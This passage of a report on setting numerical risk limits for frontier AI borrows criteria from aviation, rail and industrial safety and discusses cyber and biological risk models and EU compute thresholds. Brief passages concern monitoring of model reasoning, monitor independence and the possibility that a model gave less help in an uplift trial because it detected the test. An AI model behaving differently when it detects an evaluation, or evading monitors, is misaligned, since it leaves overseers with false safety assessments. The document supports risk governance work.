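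"Positive risk balance" applies similar reasoning to automated driving. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government said that authorities should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm overall than human drivers. The usual measure is deaths or injuries per kilometre driven. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted, so a car could beat that average and still be more dangerous than the sober commuter it replaces. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 avoids this problem by requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers, though nobody keeps separate accident statistics for such drivers.

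AI developers increasingly use a looser version called marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for choosing inconsistent baselines. Koessler and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, or even those that competitors are about to release. If it does, each company can cite other companies' recklessness to excuse its own.

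Risk can also accumulate across releases. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6. GAMAB forbids any increase, but it was designed for replacements. A new metro usually replaces an old one, while a new model may run alongside its predecessors, so two models can together cause twice the harm of one even if the second is no worse than the first.

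### A share of background risk

Minimum endogenous mortality, a criterion of German origin, appears beside GAMAB in the European railway standard EN 50126. "Endogenous mortality" here means deaths connected with technology and everyday activities, such as transport, machines and sport, leaving out illness and congenital conditions. The rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, for whom the standard gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. A new transport system may add no more than 5% to it:

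0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ per person per year

The 5% comes from assuming that a person lives with about 20 technical systems and that each may take an equal share of the risk. Like the 100 failure conditions in aviation, this is a convenient guess. The American nuclear objective for prompt death uses 0.1% of a different background risk and is 20 times stricter, so regulators who agree to compare with background risk can still set very different limits. Accidental death rates among children in rich countries have also fallen well below 2 × 10⁻⁴, so recalculating the 5% limit from current rates would tighten it considerably.

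### Cost against benefit

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines a cost test with two limits on the yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. The cost test applies between these limits, where the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

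HSE justified the lower limit, a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, by comparing it with everyday risks. It is far below the average yearly risk of death from all causes, about 1 in 100, and close to the risk from using electricity. The upper limits come from HSE's earlier work on nuclear power and reflect the activities that are hardest to control. HSE admits that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

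The cost test therefore settles most decisions. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. Suppose a new alarm would lower the chance of an accident that kills one person at a plant by 1 in 100 a year for 20 years. It would prevent 0.2 deaths on average, a benefit worth £200,000. The operator can refuse the alarm only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit, so a cost of £250,000 isn't reason enough. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, the operator would have to pay up to £600,000.

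The cost of reducing risk also depends on timing. HSE advises against most new housing near chemical plants where the yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million. This is ten times stricter than its limit for the public, because refusing permission is cheaper than making an existing neighbourhood safer. One could argue that limits for AI should likewise be stricter before release than after. Delaying an unreleased model is less disruptive than withdrawing one that hospitals already depend on, and developers cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

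ALARP can favour designs that have fewer ways to make them safe. If a model reasons in readable text, monitoring that text may be a cheap precaution, so the developer has to do it. That precaution doesn't exist for a model that reasons in internal vectors, so its developer could satisfy ALARP at a higher level of risk. A regulator can prevent this by counting the choice of architecture as one of the precautions.

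Shipping regulators have tried to account for the benefits of shipping as well as the cost of precautions. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

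### Accidents that kill many people at once

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people a single accident could kill. To limit accidents with many deaths, regulators draw an F-N curve, which gives the highest tolerable frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE's version has one fixed point, which makes an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

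The figure comes from a political decision. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials assessed the danger to people living near the oil and chemical works on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the results, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE later turned that judgement into a general limit for a "single major industrial activity", such as one company's site, a pipeline or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush at a stadium.

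To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, one needs the slope of the curve:

F(N) = C ÷ Nᵃ

C sets the overall strictness, and *a* sets how steeply the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. An accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare if *a* is 1 and a hundred times as rare if *a* is 2.

People disagree about whether *a* should be more than 1. Some favor a steeper line because one accident with 1,000 deaths can overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust in a way that 1,000 separate accidents don't, and because the public reacts more strongly to it. Others object that every victim counts the same, and that money spent on avoiding one disaster could sometimes save more people from ordinary accidents. Another reason to choose a steep line for AI is that estimates for the largest events are the least reliable and some of those events may be irreversible.

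For trains that carry natural gas, the unit of risk mattered more than the slope of the limit. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) advised the US Federal Railroad Administration to borrow limits written for fixed gas facilities. Under these limits, risk is unacceptable above 10⁻³ ÷ N a year, acceptable below 10⁻⁵ ÷ N, and ALARP between the two. The paper applied them to a whole route. Dividing the risk by the length of the track, as a widely used Dutch method does, could make a long route acceptable and a short one unacceptable when both kill the same number of people.

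Exponent (2024), an engineering consultancy, assessed gas shipments by applying the same fixed-facility limits to each mile of track. It called this conservative because foreign regulators calculate risk per kilometre. A limit per mile is stricter than the same limit per kilometre, but on a 1,000-mile route it permits 1,000 times as much risk as the same limit for the whole route, if the risk is spread evenly.

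Limits also vary by country. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ per year for dangerous goods transport in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

Industries also differ in whether the people at risk chose to take the risk. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligent AI for now. Astronauts know the danger and volunteer. Most people whom a large AI accident could kill would not have that choice, so the limits for people living near a chemical plant are a better model for AI.

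### How much a regulator must know about the design

| Criterion | Unit | Knowledge of the design needed to set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, total for system faults | Flight-hour | None |
| Aviation, each catastrophic failure condition | Flight-hour | How many such conditions there are |
| Safety integrity level | Use of the function, or hour | How often the danger arises and what else guards against it |
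| GAMAB and positive risk balance | Passenger-kilometre, kilometre or year | None, but there must be a comparable existing system |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Person-year | None |
| HSE's outer limits | Person-year | None |
| ALARP | Cost per death prevented | Which precautions the design allows and what they cost |
| F-N curve | Year, for one site or route | None, but someone must decide where one activity ends |

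A limit on the harm from a whole system can be set without knowing how the system works. Engineers need that knowledge to divide the permitted harm among components or to determine which precautions are affordable. They also nearly always need it to show, before an accident, that the system meets its limit.

### A limit on AI events that kill 1,000 people

Suppose a regulator wants to limit how often AI causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. HSE's fixed point and a slope of 1 give:

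1 ÷ 5,000 × (50 ÷ 1,000) = 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in 100,000 years

Minimum endogenous mortality, the railway criterion, would allow AI to add 10⁻⁵ to each person's yearly risk of death. Across 8 billion people, that is 80,000 deaths a year, equivalent to 80 events of 1,000 deaths each. The two criteria differ by a factor of 8 million. The railway criterion was written for systems that expose a limited number of passengers, and EN 50126 lowers the limit for systems that could kill more than about 100 people at once. A regulator who copied only the 10⁻⁵ figure would miss that correction. For a technology that can affect everybody, a limit on individual risk is far too weak without a second limit on large events.

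HSE's figure leaves open what counts as one activity. The next table shows how often such an event could occur across the industry if every developer or model were at its limit. The numbers of developers and models are invented.

| The limit applies to | Slope of 1 | Slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole industry | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 2 million years |
| Each of 20 developers | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
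| Each of 200 models | Once in 500 years | Once in 10,000 years |

Changing the unit changes the answer by a factor of 200, and changing the slope changes it by a factor of 20. Both slopes pass through HSE's point at 50 deaths. A line with a slope of 2 that started from the first line's one-death limit (1 in 100 a year) would permit the event only once in 100 million years.

A limit per query would be worse. If the industry handles 2 trillion queries a year and a regulator borrows aviation's one in a billion, the rule would allow 2,000 of these events a year. To match HSE's figure for the whole industry, the limit per query would have to be 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which nobody could test for. Queries also vary widely in how much work they involve. One may be a question about spelling and another an instruction that keeps an agent busy for three days. An agent that splits a task among 100 copies of itself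 may make 100 times as many queries, so a limit per query would allow it 100 times as much risk for the same work.

A developer can weaken a limit per model by dividing one product into many, and the frequency-consequence line for reactors has the same flaw. It is safest to set one annual limit for the whole industry, which a regulator can divide among developers. Someone then has to decide how large each share is and what happens when a new company arrives. American rocket regulators faced a simpler version of this problem. Koessler and colleagues recount that the regulators once limited three dangers of a launch separately, at 30 in a million each, and then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, but operators could now accept more of one danger if they reduced another.

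A yearly limit must also specify when harm has to occur to count. Building a biological weapon may take several years, so a rule that counted only deaths within 12 months of a model's release could miss the deaths the weapon caused. For models with downloadable weights, it would be better to count all the harm a release is likely to cause, whenever it happens.

### Objections to borrowing the numbers

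The Frontier Model Forum doubts the comparison with aviation because AI lacks incident data, a problem that also troubled participants in the OECD discussion. Aviation's limits are based on data and well-understood ways of failing. The lack of data is a serious problem when checking a system against a limit, but less so when choosing the limit. HSE's figure for 50 deaths was based on what a government would tolerate at Canvey Island, and the railway figure was based on the deaths of children, so neither required a record of accidents with the new system.

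The objection does hold for criteria that compare a system with an older one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems, notes that AI is entering work such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, where people have relied on instinct and no historical record shows what failure rate society accepts. No major jurisdiction has yet carried out the public decision-making that the proposal needs. Whether a baseline is available may also depend on the danger. Cybercrime has a long record, as the OECD participants observed, but AI systems acting against their developers' wishes do not.

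Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators can choose which harms to include, much as courts don't hold people liable for every distant effect of their actions. This is their reply to the objection that a general-purpose model has too many uses to assess. A limit might cover only single events that kill many people and follow directly from the use of a model, and exclude indirect effects such as job losses. This makes the rule workable, but the risk estimate can still be incomplete because analysts can count only the ways such an event could happen that someone has thought of.

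Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into such a threshold. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure covers hazards that the FAA calls "statistically controllable", which excludes hijacking. Regulators address hijacking through measures such as locked cockpit doors and passenger screening. Applying the same figure to terrorists who use a chatbot would go well beyond its original purpose. Still, the people at risk presumably care little whether a fault or a criminal kills them, so there is a good case for including misuse in the limit on total harm. The risk estimate then depends on how many people want to cause such harm and how capable they are. Governments know more about both than developers do, and both can change within months.

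Neither aviation nor industrial control relies on a failure rate for software. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will wear out, but a programming mistake is there from the start and causes every copy to fail whenever the right conditions arise. The FAA says that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and instead accepts a disciplined development process that becomes more demanding as the possible consequences get worse. IEC 61508 likewise applies its numerical targets to random hardware failures and prescribes methods for avoiding mistakes in software. A developer who claims one in a billion for a neural network "as in aviation" is therefore citing a criterion that aviation regulators don't apply to software.

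One can still define a failure rate for a model by treating the situations it encounters as random. For example, a car's pedestrian detector has a failure rate for a given mix of roads and weather. That rate is no longer valid when the mix changes, and it means little when an attacker chooses the inputs.

Established industries avoid some of these difficulties by never relying on probabilities alone. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. They think AI needs both, but they consider the guarantees hard to give because training, rather than a human designer, determines a model's internal workings.

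Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe might be easier to adapt. A regulator could require that no single failure of a model, a filter or an employee be enough to cause mass deaths. This rule doesn't require estimating probabilities, and it applies to every architecture. It does require the safeguards to fail independently, which is doubtful if a monitor is a copy of the model it checks.

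Supporters of numerical limits can also point out that regulators have often set them before anyone could verify them precisely. The British chose their figure for Concorde before the aircraft had any service record, and nobody could have flown it for 10 million hours first. HSE published its account of tolerable nuclear risk in 1988 despite the view that public discussion would only provoke objections. Waiting also has risks. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that several industries got their thresholds late, often only after a disaster. The United States passed its dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed.

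These precedents support setting a limit for AI now, but they are weaker support for relying on it. The Concorde regulators could start from the accident record of other airliners, and they had strict engineering rules to fall back on if their arithmetic was wrong. An AI regulator has little of either. The limit is more useful when a system's estimated risk is far from it. If the limit is one event in 100,000 years and a developer's honest estimate is one in 100 years, the system fails even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100. If the estimate is one in 200,000 years, the same uncertainty makes it impossible to tell whether the system passes.

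## Turning a limit on harm into a limit on capability

No test can tell a developer whether its AI system will cause a disaster once in 100 years or once in 100,000. A test can show whether the system completes a particular hacking task. Koessler and colleagues propose getting from one to the other in three steps:

1. State the acceptable harm as a likelihood and a severity.
2. Build a risk model, a calculation that sets out how an AI system's capabilities could lead to that harm and how likely each route is.
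3. Find the capabilities at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

Those capabilities become the thresholds that the developer tests for. Starting from harm makes limits for different dangers comparable. A company that sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately may unknowingly accept a hundred times as many expected deaths from one danger as from the other. Fixing the limit in advance also stops a company from deciding that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues want the limit to be on the absolute increase in harm, because the same percentage rise means many more extra deaths if the cause is common, like heart attacks, than if it is rare, like shark attacks.

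Even so, Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to determine capability thresholds and want the estimates only to inform the choice. Estimating risk is difficult partly because companies know what their systems can do, while governments know more about attackers and weak points in society. To make it harder for a company to steer the estimate, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps of an attack.

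A company that exceeds a risk limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that appears to permit too much risk if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. That is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company that may set aside any inconvenient estimate hasn't really accepted a limit. It should at least have to explain its reasons to someone outside the company.

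### From a scenario to a probability

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the most detailed method for building the risk model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, developed it by modelling cyberattack risk.

Analysts begin with scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues' lists of these would give 560 combinations, so they kept a small set of plausible scenarios, most of them familiar from past incidents, that AI was likely to affect. Each scenario has four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.

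The analysts then estimate the baseline, the values those quantities would have if attackers made little or no use of AI. They draw on incident records and ask a specialist to review the figures. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with plenty of data.

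To estimate the effect of AI, analysts need an indicator of capability, usually a score on a set of test tasks. They look for tests that researchers respect, that resemble the attack in question, and on which the best systems still score well below the maximum. Measuring such a score fairly across different designs is a separate problem. Experts then consider a model for which a given task is the hardest it can solve more than nine times in ten. They estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to complete a particular step of the attack. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts join the estimates into a curve that relates capability to probability.

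An invented example shows how such a curve yields a threshold. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the baseline damage is $10 million a year. A regulator allows AI to add $20 million a year. If AI changes only the success rate, that rate can rise to 3% before damage exceeds the limit. The experts think the rate would be 2.5% with a model that can solve task 3 and 6% with one that can solve task 4, so the threshold lies between those tasks. But suppose a model that can solve task 3 also doubles the number of attempts. The damage is then 2,000 × 0.025 × $1 million = $50 million, or $40 million above the baseline, and the developer would have to add safeguards before its model could solve task 3.

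### Eliciting and combining the estimates

Murray and colleagues collect these answers with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them and revise them, and the analysts then combine the results. For each quantity, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the danger in question, and such people are scarce.

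This is why, in the main application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of nine scenarios. Language models took the experts' place for the other eight, and one person checked their answers for implausible values. In the tests that Murray and colleagues describe, the simulated experts were consistent, with estimates that differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on which of two similar hacking benchmarks they used. However, they agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts. Their estimates could therefore be consistent but wrong, and it is somewhat circular to rely on language models to judge the danger of language models.

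Steps that must all succeed are multiplied. If an attack has three steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack works 12.5% of the time. For alternative routes to the same goal, the analyst works out the chance that at least one succeeds:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing a value for every quantity from the range an expert gave. The result is a spread of possible yearly damage instead of a single figure. A regulator who wants to be 90% sure that damage stays below a limit can check whether at least 90% of the simulated results fall below it.

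The method can go badly wrong if errors in the estimates are correlated. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts think it equally likely that a new model gives attackers a 90% chance at every step or a 10% chance at every step. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 3% chance of success. The correct average is about 30%, because the chances are either high at all five steps or low at all five. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by taking all the values in each run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together. But they still treat some related quantities as independent. For example, the number of attackers in their calculation doesn't grow as success becomes more likely.

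They also acknowledge that the simulation covers uncertainty about the average damage but not the variation between attacks. If a few enormous attacks cause most of the harm, the method probably underestimates it, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately. Most limits on catastrophic harm are meant to prevent attacks of this kind.

### Bands instead of points

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system rather than the attacker. A neural network has no parts whose failure rates can be combined, as nuclear engineers combine those of pumps and valves, and further training can change how it behaves. Assessors therefore work through a list of the system's "aspects": its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the areas of society it could affect. They ask how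 each could cause harm, including through incompetence, and trace chains of events forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

For each chain, the assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band, with reference examples to guide them, and write down their evidence and assumptions. The bands cover whole orders of magnitude because Wisakanto and colleagues don't think the data support anything finer. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. Murray and colleagues summarise the likelihood calculation as a product of three probabilities:

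P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

If testing establishes the first probability but assessors know each of the others only to within a factor of ten, the product can vary by a factor of 100. Assessors can use estimates this uncertain to decide which dangers deserve attention, but not to place a threshold between task 3 and task 4.

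Murray and colleagues worry that such a broad search produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. They concede that their own selection is too narrow, because it favours attacks that have happened before. The two methods would work well together, with a broad search in bands to choose the scenarios and detailed estimates for the few that matter most.

### The equations applied to cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put the cyber thresholds of several AI companies on a common scale of expected harm. For each type of attack, or "pathway", the expected yearly harm is

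H = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI and without it, summed over all pathways:

ΔH = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Finally, they multiply by a number, s, for the release condition:

harm under a release condition = s × ΔH

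A public interface has a multiplier of 1, and restricted access has a lower one. Downloadable weights have a higher multiplier because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

The baseline is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from scaling up British and American surveys of victims and adding evidence on security spending. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. For comparison, losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten pathways, choosing values of N, P and h so that the pathways' costs add up to the total. Some of that total is money organisations spend on protecting themselves, but the equation treats it as the result of successful attacks.

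One of the ten pathways is ransomware against large companies. Its baseline is 50,000 attempts × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Over all ten pathways, AI adds $67.9 billion a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a figure they borrow from California's legal definition of a catastrophe, exposure must fall to

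1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 1.5% of public access

The harm AI adds is proportional to the baseline cost of cybercrime. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, AI adds $13.6 billion, and exposure has to fall only to about 7.4%. If it costs $1 trillion, exposure has to fall to about 0.7%. A tenfold uncertainty in the baseline therefore changes the exposure that safeguards can allow by a factor of ten.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year, $500 billion baseline | Added harm per year, $100 billion baseline |
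|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Some multipliers are ranges because safeguards stop some attackers more easily than others. Vetting keeps out nearly all low-skilled criminals, but a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate company.

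### How far to trust the result

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of these inputs themselves, including all the multipliers. They call the results illustrative and say that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent checks. They also left out the simulation that Murray and colleagues prescribe, so each result is a single figure without an uncertainty range.

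Some of their choices make the estimate too high. For example, they don't count the ways AI helps defenders, even though about 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders cancelled half of the harm from these crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

Another choice makes the $67.9 billion total too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The $12 billion for ransomware includes only the extra attempts. If the existing attackers also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60% too, the general equation would give 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million − $100 billion = $32 billion. The same change to all six pathways where the model raises the success rate would bring the total to about $164 billion, and exposure would then have to fall to about 0.6%.

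The comparison with $1 billion is also loose, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. California's figure refers to the damage from a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A closer comparison, using their inputs and average costs, sounds far less alarming than a total 68 times over the limit. On the two pathways where an average success costs more than $1 billion, AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one in roughly 380 years. Using averages leaves out some costly attacks, because AI also adds about one attack every three years on a pathway where the average cost is $500 million, and some of those could easily pass $1 billion. The same inputs imply about seven billion-dollar attacks a year without any AI, which ought to be easy to check against incident records.

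The calculation also does little to help set a capability threshold. The capability indicator is how often a model completes a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, which Mythos Preview did in six of ten attempts. The added harm would be $55.9 billion for a model that succeeded in two of ten attempts, and still $49.9 billion, about fifty times the limit, for one that never succeeded. Public access would exceed the harm limit at any score, so the limit can't be used to determine which score is too high.

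Anterola and colleagues justify their threshold separately. They would require stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate is reliably above zero, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. They say this threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed. It is easy to test, but it isn't the conversion from harm to capability that Koessler and colleagues had in mind. The equations provide a limit on access instead.

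### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons and concluded that they couldn't defend any number. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can use records to correct a bad estimate of N, P or h. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that N is close to zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is hypothetical.

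Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is weak. Thirty years without an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one attack in ten years. A regulator who wants to limit such attacks to one in 100,000 years learns almost nothing from this bound.

There is no good indicator either. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covers a whole attack, has been validated by more than one organisation, and still leaves room for models to score higher, but they found none. Models do very well on written questions about biology, but an attacker also needs materials and practical laboratory skill. If the chance of success at one step is already 50%, even perfect advice on that step can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

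The closest thing to a full test is an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. In Anthropic's trials, people working with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Assessors then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have given less help because it detected the test.

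Anterola and colleagues describe a study that could produce a number for the threshold, rather than proposing one themselves. Experts would estimate the effect of AI at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, with the increase concentrated in the practical stages that now hold attackers back. Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design are already weakening those barriers, so the threshold may be needed before anyone has done the study.

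Developers can set a threshold without a number. OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied stricter safeguards against biological risks as a precaution, without conclusive evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

### Where the design of the model enters

These equations don't require a different harm limit for each architecture. Harm per success depends mostly on the target, though an AI model might help a criminal demand a larger ransom. Architecture affects risk mainly through the success probability, the number of attempts and the safeguards.

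The success probability depends partly on how much computing an attacker can afford. On the simulated network attack, letting a model use ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If a design makes each token cheaper, more criminals can afford the larger number of tokens.

A redesign can also make the curve from test scores to probabilities inaccurate. When experts hear that a model can solve a certain task, they infer what else it can do from their experience with existing designs. Murray and colleagues' method also assumes that a model which solves a hard task can solve the easier ones. If a new architecture is very good at finding software flaws but loses track of long plans, the same score may correspond to a different probability, and the experts should answer the questions again.

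Cheaper computing also raises the number of attempts. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, doubling the extra attempts on every pathway doubles the added harm to $135.8 billion and halves the permitted exposure to about 0.7%. A mixture-of-experts model that scores no higher than a dense one could still have this effect because it costs less to run.

Safeguards enter through the release multiplier, which Anterola and colleagues break down further:

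s = access × capability retained × speed × detection failure + leakage

Access is the share of attackers who can reach the model. The next two terms are how much of the model's capability and speed those attackers can use. Detection failure is the share of misuse that monitoring misses, and leakage covers routes around the safeguards, such as theft of the weights.

The imaginary Models A and B differ in detection failure because a monitor can read A's reasoning but not B's. As before, the monitor misses 5% of attacks with A and 50% with B. Assuming that vetting lets in 10% of attackers, that those who get in have the full capability and speed, and that nothing leaks, A's multiplier is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% and B's is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. If the multiplier must stay below 1.5%, A passes and B fails. B's developer could still comply by vetting customers more strictly, so that fewer than 3% of attackers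 got in.

If the baseline is $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the permitted exposure is 7.4% and both models pass. A tenfold difference in how well people can monitor the two designs matters less than it should when the baseline is this uncertain.

The formula also shows the limits of monitoring. If leakage through thieves or insiders is 2%, even Model A's multiplier rises to 2.5%, and the model fails no matter how readable its reasoning becomes.

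### The charge of false precision

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Some were sceptical of elaborate risk models. Breaking an attack into finer steps requires more estimates, and if those are poor, the extra detail creates a "false sense of accuracy". Small changes in the assumptions can change the conclusion. Nobody has checked the models of catastrophe against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened.

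Anterola and colleagues had two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a large company's network succeeds. A simulated network gave 60%, while multiplying the estimated success rates of the separate steps gave 8.4%. They used the higher figure and left the sevenfold difference as an open question.

The usual reply is that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. A company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written it down. Murray and colleagues argue that a number is also easier to prove wrong than a prediction that risk will rise "significantly". If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the damage stays flat, something in the model needs fixing.

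This is convincing for a tenfold rise but less so for smaller ones. An extra $67.9 billion would raise the cost of cybercrime by about 14%. Surveys that use the same method every year might detect that increase, but it would be hard to show from them that AI was the cause. Jackson and colleagues note that common databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI played a part. For biological attacks, there may be no data to compare with the prediction until it is too late to prevent an attack.

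An explicit estimate is still useful even if it is inaccurate, because other people can see which assumption they disagree with. If a company had simply declared its safeguards adequate, no one could have seen the gap between baselines of $100 billion and $500 billion. The workshop's participants favoured estimating to the nearest order of magnitude and using several risk models built on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage, but if both imply that vetting customers would prevent more of it than filtering answers, that is enough to choose between the two safeguards.

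It is harder to show that a system is below a limit than above it. Jackson and colleagues point out that many risk models may give only lower bounds because they leave out some scenarios, so the actual risk could exceed the limit even when the estimate doesn't. In the cybercrime calculation, the estimated harm from public access exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of baselines, and would still do so if defenders cancelled all the added harm from common crimes. The estimate for vetted access is below $1 billion, but only because of multipliers that nobody has measured. A developer who wants to rely on vetting would need to measure how many attackers get through.

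## Using training compute to decide which models to examine

A risk model can take up to a month of expert work, so regulators can't demand one for every AI model. They need a quick way to choose which models to examine, and in Europe and the United States they mostly use training compute, measured in FLOP.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model that can only transcribe speech or detect pedestrians for a car isn't general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

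Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that its model is an exception because it is less capable than the most advanced models, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards don't support this argument, because the classification depends on what the model can do.

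The Commission can also put a model that falls below the compute threshold in the same class as models above it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists criteria for doing so, including the number of users and access to tools.

The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September 2026. That summer the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its deadlines. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them since 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

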